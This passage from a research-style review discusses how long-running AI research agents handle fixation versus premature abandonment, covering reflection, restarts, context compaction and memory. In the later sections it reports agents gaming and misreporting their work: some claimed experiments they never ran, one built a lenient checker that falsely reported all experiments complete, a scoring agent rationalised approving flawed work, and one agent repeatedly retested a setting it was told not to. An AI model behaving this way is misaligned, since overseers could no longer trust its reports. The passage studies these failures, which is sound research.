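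Du and Chung also looked at what agents did in the ten ticks after each of 92 reflections. In 71.7% of cases, the agent ran experiments that deepened or validated its existing direction. Without a matched control, we can't tell whether reflection caused this. Because the Supervisor refused most pivots, agents might have kept their direction just as often without reflecting. A fairer test would compare agents at the same stage of a project with and without Meta Reflection, keeping the Supervisor in both groups.

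One example does suggest that reflection changed an agent's behaviour. The agent had been studying how a game-playing AI keeps track of walls and corridors, which had little to do with planning. After a review pointed this out, the agent applied the same method to a better target, the boxes that the AI has to move.

The choice of questions also favours persistence. All three came from successful papers, so there was something worth finding. Many real projects have nothing comparable to find, and keeping an agent on one of those for longer would waste its time. Even on the planning task, agents often committed to weak ideas. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 agent proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details.

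The Supervisor has instructions to approve most first proposals, so it does little to filter out weak ones. An agent can spend at most 130 ticks working with the others, and one weak proposal can take up almost half of that.

### When a minimum commitment helps

A minimum commitment prevents an agent from abandoning a good direction too early, but it also makes a bad one harder to leave. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the agent would otherwise drop good directions.

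Suppose a good direction produces a finding after 60 ticks and a bad one never does. An agent that is free to pivot drops every bad direction at tick 20, but it also drops some good ones. A committed agent always continues for 60 ticks. These are the average numbers of findings per 100 ticks:

| Good directions dropped by the free agent | Free agent, half of directions good | Committed agent, half good | Free agent, a quarter good | Committed agent, a quarter good |
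|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

If half of the directions are good, imposed commitment doubles the number of findings for an agent that would otherwise drop 80% of the good ones, but reduces it by a quarter for an agent that would drop only 20% of them. If only a quarter of the directions are good, commitment increases the number of findings only when the agent would otherwise drop more than 60% of the good ones.

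This example assumes that the free agent never gets stuck. A fixed period could also help an agent that gets stuck, if it had to justify continuing when the period ended. In Station, however, continuing is easier than pivoting. An agent can extend a project just by declaring the extension, but to pivot it has to write a new proposal, survey earlier papers and get the Supervisor's approval.

Different models may also need opposite advice. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) tested 12 models on Eleusis, a card game in which players try to work out a secret rule, and placed them on a scale from overcautious to reckless. Telling all of them to gather more evidence could help the reckless models but hold back the overcautious ones. Penalising words that signal a switch could likewise help some models and hold back others.

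### Signals that could tell the two errors apart

Instead of counting failures, an agent can check how informative its tests were and how much its recent attempts differed:

| What to check | Sign of premature abandonment | Sign of fixation |
|---|---|---|
| Why the last test failed | The agent does not know, or it found a bug | It traced the failure to the idea itself |
| Whether the test can detect success | It also fails on a case known to work | It works on the known case but still fails on this idea |
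| What changed between attempts | The whole approach, after one or two tests | Only the seeds, settings or wording |
| Whether results are improving | There are too few repeats to tell | Repeated measurements show no real gain |
| How the claim has changed | It rules out a whole class of methods after a few runs | It gets narrower after each criticism |

An agent could check most of these by rereading its log, and Station's prompts already cover several of them. A scaffold could automate some of the checks, for example by counting how many recent experiments changed only a setting. It could then choose the reflection prompt that fits the problem instead of picking one at random.

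Testing a known case takes an extra experiment, but it gives the agent outside feedback, which the models in Huang and colleagues' study lacked. In the shadow evaluations, the Personas agent could have trained a model on data already known to cause emergent misalignment. If its experiment had missed the effect in that model too, the agent would have had good reason to distrust its negative finding.

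An agent that has made both errors, as in the shadow evaluations, may need to return to an idea it dropped. In Station, returning to it would count as a pivot, and the Supervisor would probably refuse it until the 60 ticks had passed.

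## Tests of context resets and fresh starts

Reflection and minimum commitments leave an agent's history in its context, including failed attempts that it may imitate. Clearing the context lets the agent choose its approach again but can also throw away working code and useful lessons.

### What a long run does to the context

Failed attempts lengthen the context, and *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how models' performance drops sharply as the context grows. Most scaffolds therefore compact the context when it is nearly full. The model summarises its work, the scaffold deletes the history, and the model continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that repeated compaction can only lose more information, because each summary builds on the one before.

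In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost when an agent's context is replaced with a summary. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

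In real coding sessions, compaction summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build and 36% of those about how to work. An instruction to explore for two days before settling on an approach belongs to the second group, so compaction could remove a rule meant to prevent fixation.

These losses often had little effect on benchmark scores. On PaperBench, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with frequent compaction as with rare compaction, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. Salle and colleagues explain the small effect by noting that the goal in these benchmarks never changes and the agent's work stays on disk, so the agent can recover most of what a summary leaves out.

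An agent's saved files may not include the reasons behind its earlier decisions. When the researchers deleted GPT-5.4's reasoning before each summary, its PaperBench score dropped from 0.59 to 0.43, but the same change did not hurt the other two models. They did not track whether agents changed their approach.

A summary can also carry the old framing forward. If it lists approach B as failed and tuning approach A as the next step, but omits that B failed only one short test, compaction could make the agent more fixated on A, because the agent can no longer see how weak the evidence against B was.

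### Four remedies

Compaction is one of four ways to deal with a long history:

| Remedy | What the working agent sees | What happens to the files |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of its own work | They stay |
| Reset with notes | The task and notes from the previous session | They usually stay |
| Subagent with a clean context | Whatever the main agent tells it | It may or may not have access to them |
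| Independent restart | Only the original task | The scaffold restores the starting files |

A subagent can take a fresh look at a problem, but the main agent keeps its own history and decides what to do with the answer. Only an independent restart removes both the old conclusions and the old code. The accidental session resets in the CRUX case studies left the project files in place, and the agent kept the same approach afterward.

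### The arithmetic of restarts

Suppose half of all runs pick a workable direction, which then succeeds with probability 0.3 each hour. One eight-hour run succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.7^8), or 47%. A two-hour run succeeds only 25.5% of the time, but at least one of four such runs succeeds 69% of the time. The short runs do better because a bad choice uses up two hours instead of eight.

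Set-up time can reverse this result, because every independent restart has to repeat the set-up:

| Set-up time per run | One 8-hour run | Two 4-hour runs | Four 2-hour runs | Eight 1-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 62% | 69% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 46% | 55% | 48% | 0% |
| 3 hours | 42% | 28% | 0% | 0% |

If the set-up code works for any direction, a reset that keeps the files can beat both options. An agent that spends three hours on set-up once and then tries a newly chosen direction in each of the remaining five hours succeeds 56% of the time. If it returns to the same direction every time because of its notes, its success rate falls back to 42%.

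The calculation also assumes that the model chooses a direction independently in each run. If it always picks the same direction on a given task, four two-hour runs succeed 47% of the time, the same as one long run. Real attempts seem to share causes of failure. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites a coding agent that solved 33% of tasks on its first attempt and 50% within five fresh attempts. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved 87% within five.

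Yang argues that clearing the context before a retry always helps, citing another agent that improved only from 76% to 81% over three attempts in the same context. But that shortfall could also arise because some tasks are much harder than others, which probably explains the shortfall of the agent that started afresh each time.

In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out a general theory of restarts for algorithms whose running time depends on chance. If the distribution of running times is known, the best policy is to restart after a fixed time, or never. If it is unknown, using runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on makes the expected total time longer than under the best policy by at most a logarithmic factor.

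Jain and Vedam (2026) point out in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* that this guarantee does not cover a fixed budget. They prove that for any cut-off shorter than the budget, an uninterrupted run does better on some tasks.

### When to restart

Jain and Vedam used recorded runs to estimate the effect of restarting coding agents after 16 of their 30 model calls. On seven bug-fixing tasks, they estimated that restarting raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.3 percentage points and lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 42.3. DeepSeek often found its solution after the sixteenth call, so restarting discarded runs that would have succeeded. Luna's gain came from a single failed run and disappeared when the researchers added 12 more tasks.

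A monitor that predicts failure could avoid some of these losses, but even an accurate one can do harm if restarted runs rarely succeed. Suppose half of runs would fail, and a monitor correctly classifies 90% of both the failing and the successful ones. Restarting every run it flags as failing lowers the overall success rate by 5 percentage points if restarts never succeed, and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time. Before restarting a stuck agent, one therefore needs to know how often a new run succeeds in the time left.

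Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, directly estimated the chances of success from continuing and from restarting. They resumed the agent many times from different points in each of 47 failed coding runs by Qwen3.6-27B to see where its chance of success fell. For the 30 runs with a good restart point, they then started the task again with only the remaining budget. These restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

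The timing of restarts mattered a lot. Restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered expected success by 7 percentage points, and restarting each run where AI judges placed its first mistake would have lowered it by 3 to 8 points.

The biggest drop in an agent's chance of success typically came 28% of the way through a run, and usually no later than its first edit to the code. In four runs that Shen and colleagues read closely, the drop usually came when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. By the time an agent gets stuck and writes notes for a successor, it may have treated that diagnosis as fact for most of the run. Their method took about 331 resumed runs to analyse each failure, which is too many to guide a live agent.

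### Keeping the files without the reasoning

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu et al., 2026) tested what a new run should keep from the one it replaces. A small monitoring model stopped coding runs that seemed likely to fail, and the same agent tried again with a clean context. In one version, the agent also started with clean files. In the other, it could inspect the old run's code changes and switch them on or off. The changes started switched off, and the prompt described them as unverified.

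| Treatment of Qwen3.6-27B's runs | Tasks solved | Wrongly stopped runs that then failed | Correctly stopped runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 66.6% | – | – |
| Independent restart | 66.8% | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| Clean context, old changes available | 71.8% | 8.8% | 28.9% |

The independent restart rescued some failing runs but lost almost as many good ones. Offering the new run the old run's changes rescued more failing runs and lost fewer good ones, but it used 44% more tokens than uninterrupted runs, compared with 18% more for the independent restart. Wang and colleagues did not pass on a written summary because they had noticed that long summaries led the new run to follow the old run's faulty reasoning.

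Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, found that a short written record can be essential. Their system lets an agent return to an earlier point in its run, restoring both its context and its files, and adds a memory of what it learned from the abandoned attempt. They tested GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks and removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
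|---|---|
| Continue without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Failed attempt stays in the context | 65.9% |
| No memory of the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

The agent did best when it kept only a short account of the failed attempt. Leaving the whole attempt in the context removed most of the benefit. Rewinding without a memory did worse than not rewinding, possibly because the agent repeated its mistakes.

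In another test, the researchers made two copies of each of 50 stuck runs. One copy could only continue from the failed attempt, while the other could rewind to an earlier point. Both received a prompt that pointed out the repeated failure and asked for a different approach. The copies that could only continue recovered 8% of the time, compared with 30% for those that could rewind.

Restarting from the beginning was less reliable. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, agents that restarted with notes completed 70.8% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for agents that continued and 83.1% for agents that rewound. In one task on the researchers' own benchmark, an agent restarted 26 times. Each restart undid finished repairs, and the agent never got every part right in the same attempt.

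In all these runs, a checking program rejected unfinished work. On the researchers' own benchmark, it also described the first unmet requirement. Agents on open-ended research projects rarely get such reliable feedback, so they may fail to identify when to rewind or what lesson to record.

Jain and Vedam tried a simpler reset on four tasks where the agent had repeatedly sent invalid commands. After three invalid commands in a row, the scaffold cleared the conversation but kept the files and listed which ones had changed. None of the 20 runs with this reset solved its task, compared with one of 20 without it, and costs rose by 57%. The model almost never solved these tasks anyway, so the test had little chance of showing a benefit.

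### Does a fresh start lead to a new approach?

*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested agents on long visual puzzles in which a player can reach a dead end without noticing. After an agent reached a dead end, the researchers had it try again with different amounts of memory. They compared the attempts themselves because a final score cannot show whether an agent changed its approach after a reset or carried out the old one better.

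In 20 of 24 cases, the agents' first moves differed depending on what they remembered. But 79% of retries ended in the same dead end as the original attempt, and agents with the full history returned to it at least as often as agents without it. Counting a different first move as a pivot would therefore greatly overestimate how much the agents had changed.

The agents may have returned to the dead end because their summaries recorded what they had tried but gave the wrong reason for the failure, which left them no reason to plan differently. All 24 summaries attributed the failure to poor execution or missing information, such as a click that had not registered. None mentioned the real cause, which was that the agent had run out of free holes, and 15 included an instruction to resume the failed plan. Agents without any history also returned to the dead end, so the summaries cannot be the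 only cause.

Even a correct lesson may not stop an agent from repeating a failed approach. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that was instructed not to test training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) again because it caused overfitting. Over several runs, the agent tested 100 epochs at least six more times, reasoning each time that the circumstances had changed. Changed circumstances are sometimes a good reason to retry an idea, but an agent that can always find such a reason gains little from recorded lessons.

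### Laboratories' engineering reports

Companies that run agents for days have tried all of these methods, though usually without controlled comparisons. An engineer at Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "context anxiety", finishing work too soon as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. Compaction did not solve the problem, so the company's scaffold cleared the context and gave a new agent structured notes, which was meant to address early stopping rather than fixation.

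Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked this habit, and the engineer dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the same case to argue that scaffolds contain assumptions about a model's weaknesses that can go out of date as models improve.

In the engineer's web-design experiments, one agent built a page and a second agent tested and scored it. After each round, the first agent had to either refine its design or pivot to a different one. On a website for a fictional Dutch museum, the agent refined a conventional design for nine rounds, then replaced it in the tenth with a 3D gallery that visitors could walk through. This example shows that an agent can make a large change late in a run, but not how often this happens or whether the instruction to choose caused it.

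The scoring agent needed a lot of adjustment. Early versions found real problems, then rationalised approving the work anyway. The engineer still found it much easier to make a separate scoring agent sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran hundreds of agents on shared codebases for weeks. It reported in January 2026 that it still needed "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision". Its experience suggests resets can help with fixation as well as early stopping, but the company did not report how much they helped.

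### The repeated-prompt loop

The Ralph loop, which restarts an agent whenever it stops, raised two models' scores on EdgeBench by only about one point. In the version Osmani describes in *Long-running Agents*, each round resets the context, and the agent reads its plan, progress notes and rules from files.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the loop on open scientific problems. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, helped prepare 15 tasks. In each, the agent had to write a follow-up to an existing paper, and the new paper had to meet stated conditions. About half of the tasks were exploratory, such as finding where a method fails, and had no single score to improve.

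Nine agents each attempted every task, with no time limit. Whenever an agent ended its session, the researchers restarted it in the same workspace and had it assess its work, for up to five rounds. The researchers stopped early if the agent judged its submission complete. The 135 submissions took an average of 14 hours each.

No submission met all of the scientists' conditions for success, and only one included everything the task required. The researchers also found integrity problems in 114 submissions, such as claims about experiments that the agent had not run. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 submissions free of such problems.

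A submission had to pass every item to succeed. If passing 90% of the items had been enough, four of GPT-6 Astra's submissions would have succeeded. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it could have favoured its own work.

### How a lenient check survives each retry

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs. In 58, the agent checked its work too leniently. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but either reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of going back to fix it.

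In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of model at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked whether its experiments were complete by comparing them with this schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 experiments had finished, although four planned experiments were missing. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews.

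Starting a new session does not remove this kind of error, because the checking program is still in the workspace. An agent with an empty context sees that the check passes and has little reason to compare the check with the plan. It may then judge the work complete, which ends the loop. More rounds would help only if the agent checked the work against the original task in one of them.

In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol noticed its failure but did not change course. It tried many improvements to its method, then acknowledged that it had missed the main target and done worse than the baseline on three other materials, and wrote the paper anyway. Reporting a negative result honestly is good practice, but the agent had no time limit and could have kept looking for a better method.

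The slowest of the nine agents tended to produce weaker papers. For any one agent, longer runs were no better than shorter ones, but this does not prove that extra time was useless, since harder tasks may take longer. The researchers did not run the agents without the loop, so its effect on the results is unknown.

### What to carry over

A record of failures can stop an agent from repeating them, but it can also preserve the fixation that caused them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found both effects in two simulated environments. Lessons from failed runs helped agents more than lessons from successful ones, but they also produced the most cases where memory made results worse. Linking each lesson to its original evidence reduced these cases from 9.3% to 7.1% in one environment and from 9.4% to 8.9% in the other.

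Who writes the record may also matter. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) proposes that a separate agent write it from the code and results, so that the record does not simply repeat the failed agent's own explanation. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) recommends separating lessons that apply to the whole project from those that apply to only one line of work. For example, a broken data loader affects every approach, but a bad learning rate may affect only one.

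These results favour passing on working set-up code and raw results, and making old code changes available but optional. Each reported failure should include details of its test, such as its length, the number of repeats and whether the same test could detect a method known to work. Passing on the old diagnosis and the proposed next step is riskier.
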